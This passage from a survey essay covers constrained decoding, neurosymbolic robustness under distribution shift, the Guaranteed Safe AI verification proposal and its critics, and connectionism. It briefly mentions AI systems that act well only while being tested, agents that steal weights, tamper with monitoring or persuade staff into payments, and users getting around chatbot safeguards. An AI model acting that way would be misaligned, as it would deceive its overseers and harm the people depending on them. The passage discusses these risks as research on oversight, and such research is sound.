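Diffusion language models fill in a whole text over several rounds and can predict each position separately within a round. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) uses these separate predictions to sample exactly under a rule written as a finite automaton. The algorithm first draws the automaton's state at the middle of the text, then at the middle of each half, and so on until it can draw single tokens that connect the chosen states. The proof of exactness covers the distribution within one round.

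Compiling a rule into a circuit keeps both the guarantee and the exact probabilities, as long as the circuit is small enough to build. Xu and colleagues note that compilation is efficient for rules of bounded treewidth, in which the links between outputs form a pattern close to a tree. But even a single inequality can require too large a circuit. De Colnet constructs rules of the form "the weighted sum of these outputs must reach this threshold" whose decomposable circuits all have exponential size. These rules use very large weights, with about 2n binary digits. For a limit on ordinary sums of money, a circuit that tracks the running total stays small enough to build.

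Training can use random samples instead of exact sums. Sampling errors then affect what the network learns, but the output is still guaranteed to satisfy the constraint if a hard layer or mask enforces it. Without such a layer or mask, the constraint is only soft, however accurate the samples are.

Relaxing the constraint with fuzzy logic replaces a #P-hard sum with a calculation that grows linearly with the length of the formula, but the network can then violate the constraint at inference. A compromise is to sum over only the few most probable solutions. This works when those solutions hold nearly all the probability, but finding them is still NP-hard.

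**Generating and checking.** This method only has to check outputs, which is the easiest of the four problems. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that this method samples valid outputs with the right probabilities, but that the number of attempts has no limit. If one text in 1,000 is valid and each attempt takes three seconds, a valid text takes 50 minutes on average. Lean provers still use it because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

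Measurements from 2025 and 2026 roughly follow the order of difficulty, though they come from different tasks and machines. Checking an agent's tool calls and masking tokens to keep JSON valid added little to the running time. Correcting the probabilities with ASAp made generation more than five times slower than masking alone. In Konathala and colleagues' test, the semantic probabilistic layer's exact sums exceeded the time limit even on 12-by-12 maps.

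## Whether constraints hold when the data change

Most of the experiments described so far tested a network on data similar to its training data. In practice, the data may differ, for instance when a driving system trained in summer is used in snow, or when a company reuses a network under new rules. Such a distribution shift can affect the satisfaction rate, the accuracy of the final answers and the correctness of the concepts by very different amounts.

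MNIST-Half, Takemura and Inoue's task with four training sums (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4), shows how the three can come apart. One wrong reading that fits all four takes a 2 for a 4, a 3 for a 1 and a 4 for a 2. A system that reads the digits this way and adds them up gives these results:

| Images | Digits it reads | Sum it returns | Sum matches its digits? | Sum correct? | Digits correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
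| 2 and 3 (in training) | 4 and 1 | 5 | yes | yes | 0 of 2 |
| 3 and 4 (new) | 1 and 2 | 3 | yes | no | 0 of 2 |
| 1 and 1 (new) | 1 and 1 | 2 | yes | yes | 2 of 2 |

### What the construction guarantees

A hard layer's outputs satisfy the constraints on every input, even a blurred photograph or random noise. A penalty acts only during training, so it can't guarantee this on new data. Suppose a network trained with a penalty for "if cat then animal" recognises animals mainly by their fur and cats by their ears. It may obey the rule on every photograph, but a line drawing shows no fur, so the "animal" score could fall to 0.4 while "cat" stays at 0.7, which breaks the rule.

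Neither method ensures accuracy. *Pinet* (2025) describes a layer that enforces numerical rules by replacing the network's output with the nearest one that satisfies them. If two outputs must add up to 10 and the network returns 6 and 8, the layer returns 4 and 6. If the correct values are 7 and 3, the total squared error falls from 26 to 18.

The layer can never increase this error as long as the correct answer obeys the rule and the allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. But this guarantee is only relative to the raw output, which can be arbitrarily wrong under a large shift. If the rule itself stops being true, the layer can make a correct output wrong. For example, if the new total is 14 and the raw output correctly gives 6 and 8, the layer changes these values to fit the old total. A designer can avoid this by supplying the right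 total with each input, which *Pinet* allows, but someone has to notice that the total has changed.

### Conservation laws in a climate model

Climate models divide the atmosphere into columns too wide to show individual clouds, so researchers train networks to predict the effect of clouds on each column. *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) describes such a network, with over 200 outputs and four conservation laws, for energy, mass and two kinds of radiation. In the version with hard constraints, the network computes all but four of the outputs, and fixed layers calculate the last four from the conservation equations.

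This version satisfied the laws to within about a billionth of a per cent, and its mean squared error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's. In networks trained with a penalty instead, increasing the penalty's weight improved conservation but also increased the errors.

The test data came from the second year of the same simulation that supplied the training data, with the same fixed surface temperatures, so these figures do not measure performance under distribution shift. Beucler and colleagues warn that obeying conservation laws does not guarantee good predictions far outside the training data, such as in the tropics of a warmer climate. This is because their energy conservation equation restricts only a sum over the whole column, so a network that predicts 5 units too much heating at one height and 5 too little at another still conserves energy exactly.

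### New digit pairs and new traffic rules

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks with known reasoning shortcuts. It includes programs that generate shifted test data and a program that counts a task's shortcuts before training. The count depends heavily on the training data. For example, if the label indicates whether an odd number of three bits are 1, 24 ways of reading the bits fit the labels when training covers every combination, and 192 fit when it contains a single example.

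Its driving task, SDD-OIA, uses computer-generated traffic scenes with the same actions and concepts as BDD-OIA, which has no shifted test set. The shifted test set in SDD-OIA uses the ambulance example, in which the vehicle may pass red lights in an emergency. Bortolotti and colleagues compared DeepProbLog and a logic tensor network with three models that have no built-in rules: a plain network, one that uses CLIP (a model already trained on images with captions), and a concept-bottleneck model, which predicts concepts and learns how to combine them. The last of these had concept labels for about 700 training examples.

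Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, tested a new method on MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd. The table combines the two studies. Scores are accuracy for the digit tasks and F1 for driving, all out of 100. They cover only answers and concepts, so the third column is inferred from how each method is built.

| Change | Method | Rule obeyed after the change? | Final answers, before and after | Concepts, before and after |
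|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half: new digit pairs | DeepProbLog | guaranteed | 98.2 → 5.8 | 42.8 → 39.0 |
| | Semantic loss | not guaranteed | 99.6 → 0.5 | 42.9 → 38.9 |
| | Diffusion model | guaranteed | 99.1 → 28.3 | 71.2 → 61.8 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd: new digit pairs | DeepProbLog | guaranteed | 70.8 → 7.3 | 0.4 → 7.5 |
| | Semantic loss | not guaranteed | 97.4 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 7.1 |
| | Diffusion model | guaranteed | 98.3 → 0.0 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
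| SDD-OIA: new traffic rules | DeepProbLog | guaranteed | 80 → 62 | 49 before |
| | Logic tensor network | not guaranteed | 82 → 72 | 46 before |
| | Concept-bottleneck model | not guaranteed | 60 → 45 | 61 before |
| | Plain network | not guaranteed | 93 → 47 | 44 before |
| | Network using CLIP | not guaranteed | 90 → 81 | 43 before |

DeepProbLog's scores on MNIST-Half are almost exactly what the wrong reading in the first table would produce. If all ordered pairs are equally common, 0s and 1s make up 6 of the 14 digits in the training pairs (42.9%) and 14 of the 36 digits in the other 18 pairs (38.9%). A network that reads only these two digits correctly gets just one of the 18 new sums right (5.6%), which is 1 + 1. The network's ability to read digits therefore hardly changed, and its errors on the new pairs came from mistakes it was already making in training. Semantic loss did even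 worse on the new sums, perhaps because a penalty does not force the returned sum to match the digits.

On the driving task, the two methods with rules lost 18 and 10 points, while the plain network lost 46. This is the best evidence in the table that rules help, since an engineer can replace a written rule but a plain network has no rule to replace. However, the network using CLIP has no written rules, and it lost only 9 points and scored highest after the change. Perhaps many decisions are the same under both sets of rules. The CLIP network's low concept score may not mean much, since neither it nor the plain network has a concept layer, and Bortolotti and colleagues had to extract their concepts with a separate method that can add noise.

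### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

Van Krieken and colleagues aimed to remove the independence assumption, which forces a network to assign high confidence to concepts that the data don't determine. Suppose two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the label specifies only that they differ. A network should reflect this ambiguity by dividing its probability between "0 and 1" and "1 and 0".

Their model starts with all the concepts hidden and reveals them in steps. In the example, it first picks 0 or 1 for one image, each with probability one half. It then predicts the other image's digit using the first choice as an extra input, so it can always pick the opposite digit. Each step treats the remaining concepts as independent, which keeps the computation manageable, but the steps together can represent the dependence between concepts. To make a prediction, the system draws several complete sets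 of concepts, applies the rule to each and returns the most common answer.

In training, the model has to guess concepts that fit the known answer, predict hidden concepts from revealed ones, and keep its guesses as varied as the answers allow. The version scored in the table needs the rule as a compiled circuit to keep its guesses varied. A version without the circuit got only 10.9% of the new MNIST-Half sums right.

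The larger gain was in calibration, or how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. On the new MNIST-Half pairs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the digits was 86.7 points for DeepProbLog, 37.9 for the DeepProbLog version of BEARS and 11.2 for the diffusion model. The diffusion model's confidence therefore gives users some warning about which readings to doubt. The paper reports exactly the same gap and spread for MNIST-EvenOdd, which may be a copying error.

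On that second task, the diffusion model got almost none of the new sums right. On BDD-OIA, without any shift, it scored 18.5 on concepts and 61.7 on actions, while DeepProbLog scored 10.4 and 63.7. It did best where the rule leaves little ambiguity. On 30-by-30 Warcraft maps, it predicted the cost of each square, and a standard shortest-path algorithm then found the right route for 97.4% of maps, compared with 80.9% for the best of the other neurosymbolic methods tested.

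### Learning one task after another

Data can also change during training. In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks but cannot keep all the old data, and it tends to forget earlier tasks. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a built-in rule reduces forgetting. The networks learned to add two handwritten digits over nine tasks. The first task had only the sums 0 and 1, the second 2 and 3, and so on up to 16 and 17, so small digits gradually disappeared from the data.

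One study compared DeepProbLog, which has the rule for addition, with a concept-bottleneck model, which had to learn to add but received digit labels for 10% of the examples. Both got about 96% of sums right when trained on all the tasks at once. When they were trained on the tasks in sequence without protection against forgetting, the rule did not help, and DeepProbLog ended with 6.9% of all sums right, compared with 11.7% for the other model.

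The rule made a large difference once the networks also rehearsed 1,000 stored examples along with their own earlier outputs for them, with DeepProbLog reaching 68.3% and the concept-bottleneck model 18.6%. The layers closest to a network's output are the most prone to forgetting, and DeepProbLog replaces them with a fixed rule. This is strong evidence for built-in knowledge, but Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues designed the task to have no reasoning shortcuts.

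They also designed two tasks with shortcuts. In one, the network sees pairs of objects and must decide whether they have the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. Each new task introduces new colours and shapes. If the first task has only red and grey objects and the second only green and blue ones, a network can use its "red" concept for green objects and its "grey" concept for blue ones without making mistakes on either task. It would then classify a red object and a green one as having the same colour.

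On new combinations of familiar objects, DeepProbLog with rehearsal was right about 25% of the time, the same as random guessing among four equally common answers. In the other task, it was right about 10% of the time on new digit pairs. More concept labels barely helped, because the network learned the right concepts in one task and corrupted them in the next.

The remedy, COOL, trains the network on a few concept labels and trains it to keep its earlier concept predictions on stored examples. It raised accuracy on the new combinations by about 60 points for the objects and 40 for the digits. Most of the gain in concept accuracy required labels for only 1% of the examples, or 12 per task for the objects and about 30 per task for the digits. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues prove that if the old network did well on past tasks and the new network's concept predictions stay close to the old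 network's, the new network also does well on past tasks, even if the rules change between tasks.

### Noise, attacks and language models

In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) studied changes in how the input looks. They built pairs of systems with the same image-processing network, followed by ordinary layers in one system and by a logic program in the other. The logic program was written in Scallop, a language for neurosymbolic programs. They distorted handwritten digits in 15 ways, such as fog, blur and rotation, and photographs in 19 ways at five strengths.

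The logic program made systems more robust when the task involved known arithmetic and many inputs, as in adding five digits, which plain networks struggle to learn. Richards and colleagues did not find this benefit in every case. When a system with a logic program had learned a shortcut, it was easier to fool with deliberately altered images than a plain network of equal accuracy.

Their measure of robustness, the share of accuracy lost, can mislead. On the driving scores above, the concept-bottleneck model loses 25% (60 to 45) and the plain network loses 49% (93 to 47). The concept-bottleneck model therefore looks far more robust, even though its final score is slightly lower.

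*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) tests a method in which a large language model translates a problem into first-order logic and a solver derives the answer. On counterfactual problems, whose premises contradict familiar facts, this method was more robust than the language model alone but less accurate. Adding step-by-step reasoning made it more accurate, but still less accurate than step-by-step reasoning without a solver. None of these experiments tests a grammar mask or rules on tool calls when a large model is given unfamiliar documents or tools.

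### Does built-in knowledge improve robustness?

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* lists some encouraging results on structured problems. Neural Logic Machines learned to sort and to reason about graphs from small examples, then handled larger ones. Another system generalized from short additions to longer ones, and from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few disks to versions with more.

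*Position* (2026) makes the stronger claim that purely neural systems keep violating constraints under distribution shift, that more computation at inference cannot eliminate these violations, and that systems with a symbolic solver maintain satisfaction. The solver does guarantee satisfaction by construction, but satisfaction is only one of the three quantities. On MNIST-Half, DeepProbLog obeyed its rule on every new pair but got 94% of the sums wrong.

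The results are consistent with each other if built-in knowledge mainly protects the reasoning step. A network cannot forget or distort a built-in rule. It can still misread the input, and the rule prevents this only if it allows just one reading, as in the nine-task sequence but not on BDD-OIA. Snow or a new camera would mainly affect perception, so the gains on sorting and arithmetic are weak evidence of how much rules would help a car in bad weather.

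### What a decisive test would need

The comparisons above often change several things at once. In the continual-learning test, one model had a rule and the other had digit labels. A decisive test would compare models with no rule, a penalty and a hard layer, using the same image network, training data and number of concept labels. It would report the satisfaction rate, accuracy and correctness of the concepts before and after the data change, including both the final levels and how far each fell.

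The evaluation would also have to vary the appearance of the inputs, the combinations of concepts and the rules separately, and include a case where the built-in rule has become false. For driving, this means using real frames from other cities and weather conditions, with concept labels for evaluation. Researchers would have to choose all settings without access to the shifted data, so that they could not tune the methods to that particular change.

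These tests also need enough repeated runs. The plain network's score on the changed traffic rules varied by 19 points between runs. With that much variation, it would take over 100 runs of each method to show that one is reliably five points better than another, and Bortolotti and colleagues had ten. An equivalent test for large language models would run the same model with and without a mask or a set of action rules, on documents and tools unlike those its designers had tested, and count correct answers as well as valid ones.

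## The proposal to prove whole AI systems safe, and its critics

Each method so far enforces rules on one part of a system, such as its output layer or its tool calls. Some researchers want to go much further and certify that a whole AI system, however capable, will not cause unacceptable harm. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors set out the plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which combines three parts:

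- A safety specification states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable.
- A world model describes what would happen as a result of the system's outputs, and how uncertain this is.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The AI system can remain a black box because its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them. The design is the same as a shield's, but the safety model covers far more of the world. One of the paper's eight examples is a system that screens DNA orders. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a poison. The world model relates molecules to disease, and the verifier must show that each sequence's risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit.

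Dalrymple and his co-authors argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a system's safety, because testers may miss a serious failure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the stronger claim that proof is the only path to controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they expect to eventually surpass the best human experts. In their plan, neural networks discover useful algorithms, but the deployed systems are generally not neural networks. AI tools turn each algorithm into ordinary code with a proof that it meets its specification, and secure hardware runs only code that has such a proof. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a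 toy example in which an automated method analyzed a network that had learned to add and wrote a Python program that does the same. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

Tegmark and Omohundro want such checks at every step towards a disaster. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. The AI's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating, so a failed check at any one of them could stop the attack.

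### Levels of assurance

The 2024 paper grades each of the three parts by how much safety it would give if it worked. The table lists some of the levels.

| Part | Low | Intermediate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the rule must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formulas for limited properties; 4: formulas whose concepts come from neural networks | 7: a complete encoding of everything people might want |
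| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 5: automated attacks that use the system's internal states | 9: a proven limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A high level does not mean that the guarantee covers much. A grammar mask, for example, has the highest possible world-model level because its rule is only about text and holds whatever happens elsewhere. A proof at level 4 of the specification scale is also vulnerable to reasoning shortcuts like those in the driving networks.

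Dalrymple and his co-authors expect early successes with properties that need little modelling. Examples are computers that nobody can log in to without valid credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in one place or can be switched off remotely. Their more distant examples include household robots, medical diagnosis and a system that designs climate interventions. They argue that the early successes would be useful even if the ambitious goals turned out to be infeasible.

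### Harms without a formula

Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The 2024 paper acknowledges this. It also warns that a substitute for "harm" that is easier to define may match people's judgement in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises against it.

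Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds the example of misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know whether an answer will end up in a private email or a political speech.

The 2024 paper suggests that AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates differ. That may improve a specification, but people would still have to decide which candidate is right. The more convincing reply is to begin with narrow rules. A commenter on Dickson's essay accuses him of attacking a straw man, because he discusses whether a machine could recognise harmful DNA in general, while the proposal was to block particular pathogens.

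The 2024 paper contains both versions. The synthesiser that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" is one of its easy cases, and the limit on the risk of harmful use is one of its eight main examples. The first is much easier because a program can enforce a list of forbidden sequences by comparing strings of letters, and a proof about that program needs no biology. But the list would miss a new virus, or a known one that a customer orders in short pieces from several suppliers. A limit on harm would cover these cases, but it requires a model of how any sequence affects the human body.

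### Models of the world that nobody can check

Dickson uses biology to show how far away such a model is. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one especially simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus can act for years. A simulation also needs data on the body's initial state. Google scientists who mapped a millionth of a human brain collected 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take about a million times as much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says proofs about DNA would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

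Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. In the earlier example of a braking train, the shield failed because it relied on a braking rate of exactly 1 metre per second squared. A sound model might put the rate between 0.5 and 1. At 20 metres per second, the train would then have to start braking 400 metres before the end of the track instead of 200, and the proof would hold for any rate in that range.

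This approach is much harder to apply to people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology. If the model allows every possible reaction to a message, the verifier can't certify any message as harmless. If it allows fewer, someone has to justify what it leaves out. Ammann's example of a useful simplification comes from Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose simulator represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, but Ammann acknowledges that the simplification's error has no certified limit.

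Dickson also expects guarantees to hold only for short periods, and a formula in the 2024 paper supports him. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is 99% over 10 steps, 90% over 100 and 37% over 1,000.

Ammann answers that short guarantees can be enough if a cautious backup controller can take over. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety a couple of steps later. A monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to the backup if they diverge. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that such monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. This seems unfair, since the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor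 tests. But a monitor detects an error only after something unexpected has happened, which may be soon enough for a power grid but not for a pathogen that has already left the laboratory.

Dickson accuses the proponents of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 paper allows guarantees that only limit the probability of harm. That is true of the paper, but Tegmark and Omohundro do propose to run only AGI that provably never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons.

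More generally, Dalrymple and his co-authors argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This second argument is weak because an attacker needs to predict only well enough for one plan to succeed, while a verifier has to cover every way an action could do harm.

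### The price of a proof

Formal proofs about even simple programs require specialised labour, and some exact guarantees are computationally intractable. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that AI can search for proofs and that checking them takes little work. One checker for MetaMath, a large library of formal mathematics, has only 300 lines of Python. They also expect AI to break proofs into parts, which shrinks the search if the AI finds the right intermediate claim. A proof of 40 binary symbols has about a trillion candidates, while two separate halves of 20 symbols have about two million in total.

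Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but doubts that it will soon help with models and specifications, on which experts have already spent millions of hours. He argues that an AGI that matches human experts would only add more experts, and that waiting for a superintelligence would be too late. Progress since 2024 seems to support both sides. Neural provers now write Lean proofs for some open mathematical problems, but many of the remaining errors are in the formal statements.

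Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that proof is the only path. The theorem states that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, because computers have finitely many states. The argument is valid for a fully described computer, but the shortest proof may be far too long to find, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a flaw exists. For a property of the outside world, the absence of a proof shows only that the axioms permit a violation, which may be impossible in reality.

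Other theorems limit what a verifier can certify. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that any sound verification system whose proofs a computer can list is incomplete, whatever its computing power. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a similar result in its title. A gatekeeper could still block everything it can't certify, but it would sometimes block safe and useful actions.

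### Does the proof describe this machine?

A mathematical proof applies to a description of a machine, and Dickson asks how an inspector would know that a particular DNA synthesiser matches its description. The synthesiser could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would require continuous, intrusive inspections, which undermines the 2024 paper's suggestion that rival parties could check each other's certificates with little trust.

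Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is tamper-proof hardware, with sensors that detect interference and erase the cryptographic keys the device needs. They list provable tamper detection among the problems researchers still have to solve. Proponents now also raise this objection in their own plans. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, Ammann says it is still an open challenge for outsiders to know that a proof is about the system in question.

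### What researchers have built

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, report a proof for the software through which an agent acts. They chose PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents, and treated the language model as a procedure that can return any action. They used Dafny to verify that the framework's effects obey a policy. The proof matches every step of PocketFlow with a step in a simpler model of it that obeys the policy, so by induction every run obeys the policy. If the policy were the refund rule from the customer-service example, no request from the language model could make the framework issue an unapproved refund of 150 euros.

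The guarantee covers only what passes through the framework's interface. Moon and Varshney say it does not cover whether what the agent writes is true, or bugs in the operating system or hardware. They cite a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for almost a decade, and also recommend isolating the agent. Language models wrote the specification and the proof. Dafny checks the proof, but the quality of the specification depends on empirical filters that reject empty or uninformative rules.

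The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a larger effort with a budget of £59m, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. It aimed to show that advanced AI can be useful behind a verified gatekeeper, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI because frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18m went to open-source tools for modelling and proof instead. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

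The programme now starts with cybersecurity. Ammann points to an earlier project by the US defence research agency DARPA in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. ARIA is backing eight projects with £22m to test whether AI can help prove properties of production software and hardware, including systems that contain AI agents. The 2026 thesis describes aims and funding but reports no results yet. Ammann leaves open how much AI can speed up the work, because that depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is.

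### Where the two sides part

Both sides value proofs about software. Dickson recommends verified code for power plants and water treatment, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours verified tools. *AI Security Priorities* adds that a proof can remove a whole class of vulnerabilities, while a patch removes only one, and that AI coding agents may make such proofs affordable.

Proponents and critics disagree about whether anyone can write useful formulas for harm to people. So far the evidence favours the critics. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. ARIA's move towards software also fits the critics' view, although Ammann attributes it to the pace of AI and the prospects for international agreement. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy grids and medical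 devices.

The larger disagreement is about how much safety the narrow properties provide. Moon and Varshney argue that the most serious failures of agents, such as stealing a model's weights, making irreversible payments or tampering with monitoring, must all cross a boundary that software can check. But an agent that persuades an employee to send a payment crosses no such boundary, because it only writes text. Hatfield-Dodds says that verified software is no substitute for work on AI safety.

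The answer therefore depends on what share of serious harm has to pass through a checkpoint where a precise rule can stop it. The closest measurement is probably from Hong and colleagues, who found that ordinary code could enforce 74% of the written requirements for office agents. But they counted every requirement equally, whether breaking it would cause a minor inconvenience or a disaster.

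## Whether an output filter makes a system's cognition classical

A refund agent behind a verified gatekeeper behaves like a clerk who knows and applies the refund rule. But the rule is in the gatekeeper, and the language model that proposes the refunds may contain nothing like it. Since the 1980s, philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued about whether neural networks can think the way rule-based programs compute. Their distinctions help separate what a filter changes in a system from what it leaves unchanged.

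### Thoughts with parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defend what they call the classical view, on which thinking is computation over symbols. Its two defining claims are that the meaning of a mental representation depends on its parts and their arrangement, and that mental processes respond to this structure. They give the example of a machine that writes P on its tape whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there. From "A and B" it writes "A", and from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" it writes "(A or B or C)".

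Connectionists model the mind as a network of simple connected units. A small network could infer "A" from "A and B" with one node labelled "A and B" that excites another labelled "A". But the first node does not contain the second, and the labels only help human readers. If someone swapped the labels, the network would run as before, whereas changing the symbols on a classical machine's tape changes what the machine does.

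Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument is based on systematicity, the fact that people who have certain mental abilities also have related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. On the classical view, this is expected because both thoughts have the same parts in a different order. Someone who memorised a phrase book could know one sentence without the other, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that nothing in a connectionist network rules out such gaps. They accept that the brain may be a network, but only one that implements a classical machine, as a computer's circuits implement its programs.

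Paul Smolensky answered that a pattern of activity can encode structure without containing separate parts. His method, the tensor product, multiplies each number for a thing by each number for its role, then adds the resulting lists position by position. In an example that leaves out the verb, John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the lover's role is (1, 1) and the loved one's role is (1, −1). John as lover gives the products 1, 1, 2, 2, and the girl as loved one gives 3, −3, 1, −1.

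| Thought | Activity of the four units | Average of units 1 and 2, and of units 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | 4, −2, 3, 1 | (1, 2), which is John |
| The girl loves John | 4, 2, 3, −1 | (3, 1), which is the girl |

No unit stands for John, yet the same averaging finds the lover in either thought. Fodor (1997) argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that this still doesn't work. Classicists object that John's numbers are not physically present in the sum, so they cannot cause what happens next, and that a network need not use this encoding. Connectionists reply that a classical program need not have a complete grammar either. That reply seems right to me as far as it goes, and it means that knowing a system is a neural network isn't enough to tell whether it processes structure.

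### Fitting a rule and being guided by one

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two English grammars that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, since a rule fits behaviour if it describes it correctly. The law of gravity fits falling bodies in this sense without guiding them. Guiding is causal, and for Quine it requires that the speaker knows the rule and can state it, so each grammar guides only the boys who learned from it.

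Noam Chomsky held that native speakers follow one particular grammar without being able to state it. Quine asked what evidence could show which of two equivalent grammars a speaker follows, since both allow the same sentences. He suggested looking at which transformations or inferences the speaker accepts. King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that most philosophers think Chomsky answered Quine's objection, but King disagrees.

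It is easier to test whether a rule guides the output of a neural system than that of a native speaker, because an engineer can change or delete the rule, keep everything else the same and see whether the output changes. The result doesn't settle whether the process is classical. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a classical machine needs explicit symbols to work on but not explicit rules, since its whole program can be wired in.

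### Four designs

In 2020 the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neurosymbolic systems into six types by how their neural and symbolic parts connect. The types help classify the designs, but they do not show which part causes the answer.

**A network trained with a logical loss** belongs to type 5, in which a rule becomes a soft constraint on training. After training, an engineer can delete the rule without changing any output. The network resembles a Danish boy who learned from a grammar book and has forgotten its rules, which helped to cause his habits but play no part in his next sentence. Training may have left something equivalent to the rule inside the network, which would be Chomsky's intermediate case. We can't infer this from a high satisfaction rate, since vacuous satisfaction produces one too.

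**Masked decoding** uses the rule while the system runs. The engine's stack of open brackets is a structured expression, and the engine operates on its form, so the engine is a small classical machine. Let Z again be the total probability of the allowed tokens at some step. Masking has the same effect as drawing tokens from the model until one is legal, so it changes the model's choice with probability 1 − Z. That is 1% of the time when Z = 0.99 and 95% when Z = 0.05. There is no sharp line between blocking some answers and causing the one that remains, because the engine's influence grows as Z falls, and the grammar alone settles the choice when only one token is legal.

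A mask gives a kind of systematicity. If a grammar that builds sentences from a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase allows "John loves the girl", it also allows "the girl loves John". The masked system can therefore write both sentences, but the network alone determines whether it writes the true one.

A shield may choose an action as well as block one. When the policy on the icy grid chooses "right" and the shield substitutes "up", the robot goes up because of the shield. But even a strict shield need not be classical while it runs. Once a program has worked out the safe cells, the shield can use a table that lists the allowed moves for each cell. The table's entries have no parts for a process to respond to. Fodor and Pylyshyn regard storing every pair of input and output as a trick that explains no ability. By their standard, a Cedar checker that evaluates "at most 100 euros or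 approved" is more classical than such a table, although both can enforce their rules perfectly.

**Logical inference over predicted concepts** is Kautz's type 3, in which a network passes symbols to a separate reasoning program, as in DeepProbLog. If an engineer replaces the car's rule with the ambulance's, the decisions change without retraining, so the rule guides them. A single addition rule also applies to any two digits. From the concepts onwards, the process meets both of Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions, but the network that supplies the concepts is an ordinary neural network.

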